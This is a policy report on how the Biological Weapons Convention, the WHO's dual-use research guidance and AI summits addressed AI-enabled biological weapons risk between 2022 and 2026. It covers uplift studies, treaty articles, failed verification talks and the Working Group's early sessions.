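# How the Biological Weapons Convention, the WHO and AI summits handled AI-enabled biological risk, 2022 to 2026

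## The treaty, the health agency and the summits: what each may do, and what counts as a safeguard

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans developing, producing, acquiring, transferring and stockpiling biological weapons. Governments could sign it from 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975, according to the *Biological Weapons Convention* page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, bringing the number of states parties (countries bound by the treaty) to 190, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) chapter *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

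The negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had governments in mind, with their laboratories and stockpiles. From 2022 onwards, governments also had to consider whether artificial intelligence could help someone, perhaps with little training, to make a biological weapon. The BWC's members discussed this in a Working Group, which their 2022 conference set up to recommend, by the end of 2026, ways of strengthening the treaty. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, dealt with it in guidance on dual-use research, meaning research with a good purpose whose results could also cause harm. Governments raised it again at the United Nations and at a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. Their legal powers differ a great deal between these settings, so a fair judgement of what governments achieved has to start from what they could have done in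 each.

### What AI might add

AI-enabled biological risk is the risk that AI systems make biological weapons easier to obtain or more harmful. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, mainly affects how easy they are to obtain, because it can gather scattered information, explain it to a beginner and help work out why an experiment failed. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. It might help a skilled user create something more harmful than anything nature has produced. The two kinds of system have begun to merge, because AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) can now operate design tools for people who could not do so alone. This account follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) wrote with more than a hundred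 other experts.

The early public alarm, in 2022, was about chemical agents. Urbina and colleagues reversed a drug-discovery model so that it selected for toxicity instead of against it, and in six hours it generated 40,000 toxic molecules. The molecules existed only as computer output, but people still repeat the figure, and MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons") retold the result in September 2026.

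In two studies, chatbots made beginners more accurate at biology problems on a computer but did not help more of them finish a core sequence of laboratory tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of problems to solve on a computer. Those with chatbots were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little experience attempt five laboratory tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks stood in for making a virus. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading chatbots of the day, without the usual safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with chatbots finished the core sequence, compared with five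 of the 76 without.

The chatbot users did get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a chatbot multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, but the range around that estimate (0.74 to 2.62) includes 1, which would mean no effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Researchers disagree about how reassuring the trial is. In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak basis for security. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, which caused some of the failure that readers had blamed on inexperience, and that 2026 models no longer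 make several of the same mistakes. Both articles come from SecureBio, a biosecurity group whose staff also worked on the Zhang study, so they are hardly independent of one another. Still, the trial tested models that are now well over a year old, and models have improved quickly since.

There is less evidence on design tools. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a synthetic virus that a Stanford team designed with generative AI and reported in August 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had described a similar case in February, noting that the virus infects bacteria, not people, and that AI designs often fail when made and tested. Access is the larger worry. One study cited in the report rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. Another found safeguards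 of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) called for several layers of defence before the capability becomes undeniable.

There are also reports of attempted misuse, though they are hard to interpret. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed five cases, from the preceding nine months, of users whose requests could have supported the development of biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in one case the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that significant dual-use research efforts have links to "state actors of concern", not as a sign of an imminent threat. Such links matter for the BWC because its prohibitions bind states. The treaty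 applies to a lone beginner using a chatbot only through the laws of the country where that person lives.

Expert opinion in 2026 leans towards worry but is divided. In a survey of more than 100 national security specialists, cited by Bettelheim and Owens, 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) takes up a warning from scientists who met in London in April that frontier models are lowering the expertise that misuse requires. MIT Technology Review noted, however, that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient. Some of the uncertainty remains because a researcher who tested whether AI helps people to make a real weapon might break the BWC, so studies use harmless stand-ins. The cautious reading is that AI already gives beginners substantial help with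 the computer-based parts of the work. Its effect on laboratory work is probably larger now than in the 2025 trial, but nobody can say by how much it raises the chance of an attack.

### The BWC's articles and organs

The BWC is a short treaty, and eight of its articles matter here.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| I | States parties never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins that lack a peaceful justification, or weapons and equipment designed to use them. |
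| III | They do not transfer such items to anyone, or help others to make or acquire them. |
| IV | Each state party takes the national measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the acts that Article I bans. |
| V | States parties consult one another and cooperate to solve problems with the treaty. |
| VI | A state party that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council. |
| VII | If the Security Council decides that a breach has put a state party in danger, the others help it on request. |
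| X | States parties exchange biological materials, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. |
| XII | A conference reviews how the treaty is working, taking account of new science and technology. |

Under Article XII, the members meet in Geneva about every five years for a Review Conference, which takes the treaty's main collective decisions. The ninth met in 2022 and the tenth should follow in 2027. A Review Conference cannot rewrite an article, but it can record an "additional understanding", an agreed statement of what an article means, and it can set a programme of work for the following years. Review Conferences have done much less with Article XII's instruction to take new science into account. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021), drawing on their involvement in the previous four conferences, wrote in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention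 Review* that states parties had never really made a systematic, in-depth review of scientific developments at a Review Conference.

Between Review Conferences, the members hold an annual Meeting of States Parties, which carries out the tasks the last Review Conference gave it. The secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, is part of the UN disarmament office in Geneva. The Sixth Review Conference created it in 2006, and in 2021 it had three staff.

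Decisions in all these meetings are made by consensus, so they pass only if no state party objects. The Review Conference's rules, taken from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, allow a vote as a last resort, but in practice delegations decide by consensus. This encourages them to bundle measures together. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a series of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, explains that a government will accept a clause it dislikes if the whole package seems worth having. But one government can also block a measure that all the others want, including a measure on AI that has nothing to do with its grievance.

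### The verification talks that ended in 2001

Verification means checking whether members obey the ban. The 1972 treaty provided no means of doing so. In the 1990s its members tried to add one by negotiating a protocol, a supplementary treaty, in a body called the Ad Hoc Group. A 1999 draft of the protocol, in the group's papers, has annexes on the agents and equipment that states would declare, on investigations in the field and at facilities, and on protecting confidential information. According to Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the plan included an international organisation whose inspectors would regularly visit declared sites and could investigate suspect ones.

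By early 2001 the delegations still disagreed widely on the draft, above all on export controls and how far inspections should go. In July the United States rejected the text, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. At the Review Conference in December the American delegation asked to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The members adjourned for a year without a final declaration, and the group never met again.

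The technical objection deserves some weight. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Environment and Biosecurity* explains that weapons work in biology can look the same as legitimate research, that it often involves proprietary methods, and that a laboratory can clean up before a visit. Chemical weapons present some of the same difficulties, but states still agreed to a standing organisation with inspectors.

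Since 2001 the BWC has had no inspectors or organisation of its own. Members exchange annual reports on relevant facilities and activities as a confidence-building measure, but nobody verifies the reports. A government that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. *Biological Weapons*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, finds no other response in the treaty. The UN Secretary-General can separately investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but this helps only after an attack.

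### Whether the treaty reaches AI

Article I bans agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, and weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes. The weights of an AI model, the numbers that make up a trained system, are neither microbes nor toxins. They might count as equipment if a state built a model solely to run a weapons programme. But the wording about equipment designed to use an agent fits a sprayer or a warhead much better than software, and it does not fit a general chatbot at all.

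Article I does apply to what somebody makes with the model. It covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it treats a pathogen designed with AI the same as a natural one. In a committee paper from the Seventh BWC Review Conference in 2011, members reaffirm that the article also covers later advances in biology and in "other fields of science relevant to the Convention". Computer science is surely such a field when people use it to design genomes.

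Two papers published in 2025 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, disagree on whether this is enough. *The INTENT Framework* argues that AI-enabled weapons still consist of biological agents, so the existing definition covers them and will continue to cover new technology. The drawback is that the definition depends on intent, which is hard to prove and easy to dispute. *Redefining Biological Weapons* argues that technology has outpaced the definition and left an "accountability vacuum". The INTENT paper has the stronger case on what the definition covers, because a biological weapon is banned even if AI designed it. But the concern about accountability remains, because it is about the tools and the people who supply them, which Article I does not address.

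Intent also matters before a pathogen is made. Article I forbids developing a weapon but does not mention research. A state that uses a model to design a pathogen for hostile use has arguably begun to develop a weapon, even if it stops before making the pathogen. A scientist could produce the same computer files to test a screening system without developing a weapon, and the treaty contains no procedure for finding out which purpose lay behind them.

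Under Article III a state may not assist others "in any way" to make or acquire these weapons. The help need not be physical, so a government that gave another state a model to speed up a weapons programme would breach the article. The article is harder to apply when a company publishes an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The company is not a party to the treaty, and international law does not automatically treat a private firm's act as the act of its government. If a government allowed the release knowing that the model would be useful to a weapon-maker as well as to many thousands of honest users, Article III does not settle whether that would be assistance, because it does not specify how much the state must know or how likely misuse must be.

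National export controls on dual-use goods already cover software and technology, according to a study of biological weapons proliferation by SIPRI (2026). A government could therefore add certain design tools to its control list. The BWC does not require this, and Article X weighs against it because it promises members the exchange of knowledge and equipment for peaceful purposes. The Working Group's members were still deeply divided over transfer controls in general when they met in August 2026, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*.

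Most of the burden on a country with AI companies therefore falls under Article IV, which requires each state party both to prohibit and to prevent. Prohibiting is fairly simple, because a criminal law against making a biological weapon by any means already covers a person who makes one with a chatbot's help. Preventing could demand more, depending on which of two reasonable readings a government adopts. If it knows that a model on its territory gives real help to weapon-makers, and that a filter would stop this at small cost, one can argue that requiring the filter is a "necessary" measure. A government that preferred not to regulate could answer that criminal law and controls on dangerous pathogens are enough, and that Article IV leaves the choice to its own constitutional processes.

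Official guidance does not decide between them. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has pointed out that the treaty does not detail how states are to enforce the ban. The *Guide to Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention* (UNODA, 2023) provides some of that detail, in chapters ranging from criminal penalties and transfer controls to laboratory security and emergency planning. It has a heading for dual-use research of concern but none for AI, and it has no formal status.

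So a state whose companies build the models must not use them for weapons or give them to others for that purpose, and it must punish people who do so on its soil. The treaty does not define when a model is dangerous, require anyone to report safety test results, or place any obligation on the companies themselves. Another government that thought the state negligent could consult it and then go to the Security Council. The United States, China, France and the United Kingdom, together home to most of the leading developers, all hold vetoes there.

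Members could fill the gaps by amending the treaty, but under Article XI an amendment binds only the states that accept it, according to NTI's summary of the convention. They could instead adopt an additional understanding at a Review Conference, for example that Article IV measures should cover AI models. This would require consensus but not ratification.

### What the WHO may do

The WHO has wider legal powers than people tend to assume, but it seldom uses the strongest. Its secretariat can publish non-binding guidance for governments, laboratories and funders. The World Health Assembly, where all member states vote, can pass resolutions that direct the WHO's staff and budget and urge governments to act, without obliging governments to do so.

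Under Article 21 of the WHO's constitution, the Assembly can also adopt regulations that bind every member that does not opt out within a set period. The best known, the International Health Regulations, require countries to report outbreaks that might spread across borders, whatever their cause, and so would apply after an attack. But Article 21 allows regulations only on quarantine and similar measures, the naming of diseases, diagnostic standards, and the safety and labelling of medical products in international trade. A rule about AI models, or even about which experiments a laboratory may run, would not fit easily into any of these categories.

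The WHO would need a treaty to do that. Article 19 of its constitution allows the Assembly to adopt one by a two-thirds vote, and the treaty then binds the countries that accept it. The Assembly has rarely used this power, notably for tobacco control in 2003 and the Pandemic Agreement in 2025. A single state cannot block a text in the Assembly, as it can in the BWC. But it can decline to join the treaty, and the United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the WHO itself.

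### What a summit declaration is worth

A declaration at an AI summit is a political statement. Under international law, a text is a treaty only if the governments behind it intended to be bound. Summit texts normally leave out language that would show this intention, and parliaments do not ratify them. A government that signs a declaration and then ignores it breaks no law and risks only embarrassment and the irritation of its partners. UN General Assembly resolutions on how states should behave have much the same status, although the Assembly can also use resolutions to create UN bodies and assign them work. A company's promise at a summit is also voluntary unless a national law or a contract makes it enforceable.

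Weak legal force has some advantages. Ministers can agree a declaration in weeks, with AI companies taking part and without the consent of all 190 BWC members. A summit can also start lasting work. The governments at the first one, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, commissioned the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU named representatives to the report's advisory panel.

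### A scale from mention to operating measure

This report defines an operative safeguard as a measure in effect that names who must act, changes what a model, supplier or laboratory does, and leaves something an outsider can check. For example, a model might refuse certain requests, a company that makes DNA to order might screen its customers, or a laboratory might need approval before an experiment. Many documents on AI and biology don't meet this definition but are still useful, so this report grades them on the four-step scale below. The scale is the report's own and isn't used by the BWC's members, the WHO or any summit. All the examples are invented.

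| Step | What puts a text or act there | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | It names the risk and asks nothing of anyone. | A communiqué notes that AI could make biological weapons easier to obtain. |
| Recommendation | It advises somebody to act. | A health agency advises universities to review projects that use design tools on dangerous viruses. |
| Commitment | Somebody undertakes to act, but the action has not begun or nobody can check it. | Thirty governments pledge to require safety tests of biological design tools by 2029. |
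| Operating measure | It meets the whole definition of an operative safeguard. | A national regulator has required developers of certain design tools to verify their users since January, and publishes its inspections. |

How a measure is classified does not depend on whether it is legally binding. Article IV of the BWC is binding law, but as applied to AI it is a commitment, because it does not specify what anyone must do about a model. A voluntary screening scheme can be an operating measure if suppliers actually run it and outsiders can see that they do. A new expert committee can be a considerable achievement, but it counts only as a commitment that governments have kept until it changes how a model, supplier or laboratory operates.

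This scale may undervalue norms, so a low grade is not proof of uselessness. CBW Events credits the BWC with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread over half a century, and the treaty did this without inspectors. But the norm against these weapons worked mainly on governments, which had armies, reputations and allies to consider. It is much less clear how far the norm restrains a small group with a capable AI model.

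National laws against making biological weapons and controls on dangerous pathogens were in force long before 2022 and already cover some AI-assisted crimes, so they are part of the starting point. On this scale, a newer measure counts towards the record of the BWC, the WHO or a summit only if there is a link between them, such as a law that cites WHO guidance or a company policy that carries out a summit pledge.

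## The WHO's dual-use guidance from September 2022 to 2026

The WHO's work on AI-enabled biological risk grew out of its guidance on laboratory research. It published a report on the health aspects of chemical and biological weapons in 1970 and guidance on responsible research with infectious agents and toxins in 2010. In September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT's release, it extended this advice to all the life sciences in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*. The WHO's later work on dual-use research builds on the framework, so the framework's few passages on AI still matter.

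The framework took more than two years to prepare, with financial help from the Canadian government. The WHO consulted science academies, journal editors and research funders in 2020, set up five working groups in 2021 and invited public comments on a draft in February 2022. Most of the experts named in the framework came from universities, government institutes, science academies, journals and funders. One worked for the BWC's Implementation Support Unit, and none gave an AI company as an affiliation.

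### Nine values and six steps

The framework treats biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research as parts of biorisk management. Biosafety prevents accidental infections and releases, while laboratory biosecurity prevents the theft or misuse of materials and information. The WHO said countries had paid much more attention to biosafety than to the other two.

The guidance is based on nine values: health, safety and security; responsible stewardship of science; integrity; fairness; openness, transparency, honesty and accountability; inclusiveness and collaboration; social justice; intergenerational justice; and public education, engagement and empowerment. Each value comes with commitments, and the most concrete ones fall under stewardship. Reviewers from several disciplines should judge whether a project's risks are in proportion to its benefits and whether a safer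 project would be just as useful. They should also consider changes to the project's design or publication plans.

The values can conflict, and the WHO does not rank them. Under openness, scientists should make their data and findings accessible, though on "rare occasions" a threat to safety or security may justify withholding something. In its checklists, the WHO acknowledges a tension between security and openness and leaves each user to resolve it according to local circumstances. A team deciding whether to publish the weights of a biological design tool could therefore cite the framework in support of either releasing or restricting the model.

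A user applies the values in six steps: assess the risks and benefits, set out values and goals, identify everyone involved, choose measures, put them into effect, and review the results. The WHO turned these steps into seven checklists for different users. The first and fourth steps differ between checklists, and the others are almost word for word the same. The step on putting measures into effect has three lines in every checklist, on considering feasibility, securing resources with a realistic timetable, and getting support from others.

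### What the WHO asks, and of whom

The framework describes measures for ten groups and includes a checklist for each of seven: national governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, civil society and the private sector. The groups without a checklist are standard-setting bodies, educators and international organisations.

The first question on the government checklist is whether the country has "legislation, regulation or guidelines" on biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research. Further questions cover whether it requires risk assessments, keeps an inventory of dual-use research, controls exports, audits laboratories and applies its rules to private ones. The WHO meant the checklist to show countries without a system what they lack, so a government could answer no to every question and still be using the document as intended.

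The WHO says research institutions should consider who may carry out a project, who can see sensitive information, and how staff can report unsafe work in confidence. Funders have more leverage. The WHO notes that they can make it a "condition of funding" that scientists identify and manage risks, and that they "may consider" reviewing the grants of those who don't. It also wants funders and journals to protect the careers of researchers who decide not to publish something dangerous.

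The main question for publishers is what policy, review process and expertise a journal has for spotting manuscripts that others could misuse. An editor who finds one can delay it, publish it with a commentary or, in serious cases, leave parts out. Companies should ask whether they have "mechanisms to verify the bona fides of the order or customer", which is particularly relevant to suppliers of synthetic DNA.

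Nearly all of this is phrased as a question or qualified with "can", "could" or "may". The WHO states that the framework "is not intended to be prescriptive", yet its own diagnosis points towards binding rules. It describes the shortage of national laws, regulations and guidelines as a core problem. A sample table also rates government oversight and reporting requirements above scientific societies' codes of conduct for preventing malicious misuse. The scores are only illustrative, but they suggest that the WHO did not think voluntary codes would be enough.

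### AI in the framework

AI comes up on a dozen pages before the annexes, usually in half a sentence. Five of these passages list it among the fields, such as chemistry, that are converging with the life sciences. The WHO sensibly concludes from this that risks not covered by either field's rules may arise where two fields meet. Two more passages are about cyberattacks and information warfare, and another two refer to the WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI in health. One is a reading-list entry for a 2020 article on the convergence of AI and biotechnology.

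Only one passage describes AI helping someone find a harmful substance, and the substance is chemical. It warns that drug-discovery systems "could also potentially be misused to identify toxic molecules", citing an experiment that Urbina and colleagues had published only in March 2022. Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote that paper, was rapporteur of two of the WHO's working groups, which may explain why the framework cited it so soon. The main text does not discuss AI models that design viruses or chatbots that guide beginners through laboratory work.

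The remaining passage, in the executive summary, comes closest to addressing AI developers. It says the section on tools and mechanisms is meant to reach people in neighbouring disciplines, including "artificial intelligence and computer science". But none of that section's ten headings is for AI developers. The framework's definition of the private sector lists drug and biotechnology companies, gene synthesis firms and suppliers of laboratory equipment as examples, but does not mention AI companies. The WHO suggests that groups without a checklist write their own, using suitable questions from the others.

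The framework nevertheless covers many makers of biological design tools. Its glossary includes bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, among the life sciences. A university group that trains a model on protein sequences is therefore doing life sciences research, so the checklists for scientists, institutions and funders apply to it. One checklist question is whether the "information, data and research methods" from a project could help somebody to cause harm, which is well worth asking before releasing a model. The framework does not cover a company that sells a general chatbot in this way.

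The framework would give even the university group little help with the answer, because it has no test for dangerous capabilities in a model and no threshold for restricting access. It warns that biological data can be misused and need protection, but it does not connect this to models' training data.

One scenario in the annex resembles an AI case but isn't described as one. A researcher at a private company studies mutations that help a pathogen evade antibodies, and a collaborator abroad uses the results to design new antibodies by computer. When they submit a paper, a reviewer worries that someone could use it to undermine existing treatments. The WHO sets out questions for the reviewer, the editor, the company and the funder, but none for whoever made the design software.

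The WHO uses some of the document's firmest wording in a scenario on DNA synthesis. It says suppliers should fill an order containing sequences from a regulated pathogen only if the customer's institution can show a legitimate interest and the necessary permits. This matters for AI because a design on a computer is harmless until someone makes the DNA, and many laboratories order theirs from a supplier. But the advice relies on a screening scheme that dates from 2009, and the WHO notes that about a fifth of suppliers do not belong to it. It says national laws "could fill this gap".

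### Putting the framework to use

The WHO promised practical toolkits to go with the framework and a review of it three to five years after publication, between September 2025 and September 2027. So far, the follow-up has consisted mainly of advice, training and meetings.

A new advisory group first met in January 2024. WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* page describes 20 members, who serve in a personal capacity for two years. It lists AI, chemistry and nanotechnology among the "associated disciplines" in which members might have expertise. The page gives the posts of 19 members, who include epidemiologists, biosafety specialists and a professor of international law. None of them works for an AI developer and no job title mentions AI, though some may have AI expertise that their titles don't show.

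The group met five times in its first year, in January, April, June and October 2024 and in January 2025, and the WHO published a report on each meeting. Its job is to identify gaps, recommend priorities and advise on the WHO's project. If it recommended safeguards for design tools, the WHO's staff would have to adopt the advice and pass it on to governments or laboratories, which could ignore it.

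Uganda piloted the framework at national level. WHO Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* opens by describing the convergence of "life sciences, biotechnology, and artificial intelligence", first as an opportunity for health and then as a source of dual-use risk. According to WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research*, the pilot culminated in a report that "serves as a key resource". Maxwell Otim Onapa, a Ugandan government commissioner, also sits on the advisory group, so he can bring the country's experience directly to the WHO. But the pilot would count as a safeguard only if it led a Ugandan ministry, funder or university to change how it approves research, and neither of the WHO's summaries mentions such a change.

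The most promising step on AI was a meeting on 30 September 2025 with major journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher (one that posts papers before peer review). WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises the discussion. Participants compared their checks, such as author declarations and outside expert review, and named AI among the technologies that make these checks harder. Their conclusions included a need for more expertise in emerging fields and better management of "sensitive data and code".

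Journals could influence the spread of design tools through how they handle code. Researchers often release a tool alongside a paper, and journals that value reproducibility encourage them to share everything needed to run it. A journal could instead accept a paper while limiting access to the model. This would have limited effect because an author can post the same files elsewhere, and the participants raised the problem of alternative publication routes. The WHO had held a similar dialogue with editors in July 2020, and five years later the participants were still calling for more harmonised ways of assessing risk.

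The WHO has also produced an online course, with about three hours of material in several languages, according to *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research*, a notice from the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies. The course is open to anybody, requires no previous knowledge and includes case studies for researchers, funders, publishers and officials. The notice mentions the misuse of emerging technologies but does not name AI. Training addresses a problem that the framework identified, which is that only a small share of the world's millions of life scientists know how to manage dual-use risks. Its effect depends on how many of them take the course, which is voluntary unless an employer or funder requires it.

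On 5 February 2026 WHO issued *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), a supplement for groups that the framework had covered in little detail. It advises laboratory leaders, biodefence scientists, editors, companies and young people, among others. It never mentions AI, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* discussed chatbots and biological design tools the same month and WHO's own meeting with publishers had raised AI four months earlier.

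Some of the supplement's language is stronger than the framework's, though it gives the WHO no more authority. Laboratory leaders "must conduct thorough risk assessments", for example, and governments "should also actively engage" scientists, funders and the public. The wording on companies is still mild. Those "operating in the life sciences domain can contribute" by adopting good safety measures and following ethical guidelines. The supplement also lists a tool for evaluating how countries and institutions manage biological risks as still "forthcoming", more than three years after the framework appeared.

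The table grades these items on the four-step scale, first for dual-use research in general and then for AI.

| Item | Characteristic wording | Dual-use research | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, 2022 | "not intended to be prescriptive" | Recommendation | Mention |
| Advisory group, from 2024 | "make recommendations to WHO" | Commitment, which the WHO has kept | Mention |
| Uganda pilot | "serves as a key resource" | Recommendation | Mention |
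| Publishers' meeting, 2025 | "the need for greater harmonization" | Recommendation | Recommendation |
| Online course | "encourages its members" to explore it (IAP) | Recommendation | Not named in IAP's notice |
| Questions and answers, 2026 | governments "can leverage" the framework | Recommendation | Not named |

### Other WHO texts

In 2024 the WHO replaced its 2006 guidance on laboratory biosecurity, and its announcement recommended that the people who run laboratories reduce the risks of new technologies, including AI. In January of the same year, the WHO addressed AI developers directly in guidance on large multimodal models, the type of system behind current chatbots. That guidance is about using such models in health care, medical research and public health, but it shows that the WHO can advise AI companies and could also do so on biological misuse.

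In May 2024, the World Health Assembly adopted a resolution urging governments to strengthen how they manage laboratory biological risks. The resolution is also a recommendation, but it has the political backing of the member states.

The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 has more legal force because it is a treaty. Its provisions on laboratory safety are commitments, but they do not require anyone to test or restrict an AI model. When the Assembly adopted the Agreement, it left an annex on sharing pathogens for later negotiation, and governments could not sign until they had settled the annex. The annex is somewhat relevant to AI because it covers genetic sequence data, which design tools are trained on, but its purpose is to give countries that share pathogens a fairer share of the resulting vaccines and drugs.

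### Does soft guidance work?

Guidance has some advantages over a treaty. A government with no rules on dual-use research can adapt a checklist at once. General questions about misuse stay relevant longer than lists of dangerous agents or techniques, which the WHO warns can quickly become outdated. The framework also covers privately funded laboratories, which national rules on dual-use research often leave out. For a country with no such rules, guidance may be more useful than a binding text that takes ten years to negotiate and that its officials lack the means to enforce.

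There is little evidence that people have adopted the 2022 guidance. The WHO's 2010 guidance was also voluntary, and in 2022 the organisation still found a "widespread lack of awareness" and few countries with laws explicitly on dual-use research. The earlier guidance may have helped, but it clearly had not solved either problem. In 2026 the WHO reported that many publishers check manuscripts voluntarily but inconsistently, and that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits. The same document names no country that has changed its rules because of the 2022 guidance, although it would have been a natural place to mention one.

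Uptake could be greater than this, because the WHO does not require anyone to report and a university that borrows a checklist has no reason to do so. The WHO advisory group may advise on a reporting mechanism, but only if the WHO asks. Without such a mechanism or the promised evaluation tool, neither the WHO nor its critics can measure how much the framework has achieved.

In its review of earlier efforts, the WHO acknowledged that training projects were often hard to sustain because funding ran out, and that countries with urgent health problems struggle to give dual-use research much priority. So the countries that would gain most from ready-made guidance are often the least able to pay for the biosafety officers, review committees and audits it recommends.

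Non-binding guidance helps most where rules are missing, but most of the leading AI developers are in a few countries that already had laboratory rules in 2022. Better oversight in Kampala could make it harder to misuse a Ugandan laboratory, whatever software the person used. That would be worthwhile, but it would not change the answers given by a model made in California or Hangzhou.

The WHO secretariat can revise the framework without negotiating a treaty, so it could at least add a checklist for developers of such AI models in the review due by September 2027.

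## The 2022 review conference and the working group's first two years

The Ninth Review Conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the conference's third day, but AI had no visible influence on the outcome. The conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) does not mention AI, and neither do the titles of the 65 working papers listed in its annex.

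The war in Ukraine mattered far more. Earlier that year Russia had accused the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme and taken the charge to the UN Security Council, where only China voted with it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained, which SIPRI interprets as a protest against Russia's diplomatic manoeuvres. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* lists the Russian charges among the events that led the treaty's members to discuss verification again.

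The United States, which had ended the previous verification talks in 2001, also changed its position. In 2021 Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the members that their efforts had been "treading water" for two decades. Richard Guthrie traces the Working Group back to that speech in *The BWC Working Group* (2023), the BioWeapons Prevention Project's collection of his daily reports for that year.

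Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, called the conference a cliffhanger. A committee reviewed the treaty article by article but could not agree on a text. On the last day the members also failed to agree on a final declaration, the usual statement of how they understand the treaty, and adopted a much shorter document instead. Guthrie (2023), in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections*, described the method as "consensus by deletion" combined with "consensus by deferral". The delegates struck out much of what they disagreed about and left the main decisions to a new body.

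### The mandate

That body was the Working Group on the strengthening of the Convention, open to every state party. The conference gave it seven topics:

- cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance after an attack, under Article VII
- organisation, institutions and money

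The group had fifteen days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures". The conference urged it to finish sooner, preferably before the end of 2025. It would work by consensus, as other BWC meetings do.

The conference also decided to develop two mechanisms "with a view to establishing" them. One would review scientific developments and advise the members, and the other would support cooperation under Article X, but neither had a design yet. Guthrie watched negotiators gradually cut the science section to a single paragraph during the final week. The members added one post to the Implementation Support Unit, bringing its staff to four.

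Two passages of the final document later conflicted. Under paragraph 16, the Working Group adopts a report by consensus "at the completion of its work", and a Review Conference or an earlier Special Conference then decides what to do with it. Under paragraphs 18 and 19, which are in separate sections on the mechanisms, the group is to make "appropriate recommendations" so that each mechanism can be established, but neither paragraph sets a date or procedure.

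In his farewell remarks in August 2026, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, credited it with breaking a 21-year deadlock and putting verification back on the agenda, according to a United Nations transcript. That claim is fair. The decision on scientific advice counts as a commitment on the scale used here, and it could cover AI as one scientific development among many, but the conference did not reach the lowest step of the scale on AI itself.

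### AI in the sessions of 2023

The BWC Working Group met five times between March 2023 and December 2024, according to its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The first session lasted two days and was about procedure. Delegates elected Flávio Damico of Brazil as Chair. He was also chairing the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons until May, so he already knew something about AI. Delegates argued over whether they had seven topics or nine, and agreed to give each mechanism its own time. Ken Ward of the United States said the group should identify building blocks for a formal negotiation, to "finally achieve an implementation agreement for the BWC".

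The working group discussed AI at its second session, in August 2023. Four of the session's ten days were set aside for science, three for developments in general and one for the advisory mechanism. Among fields outside biology that could change the risks and benefits of the life sciences, delegates cited AI most often. They expected it to spot outbreaks earlier and find cheaper routes to new drugs, but also to find cheaper ways of making pathogens more infectious or more resistant to treatment.

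Guthrie does not record which delegations made these remarks. Speakers most often cited American, British and Iranian papers on scientific developments, and they cited British, Russian and Iranian papers on the mechanism. Governments that are usually political opponents therefore shared an interest in the science, but this does not show that all of them were worried about AI.

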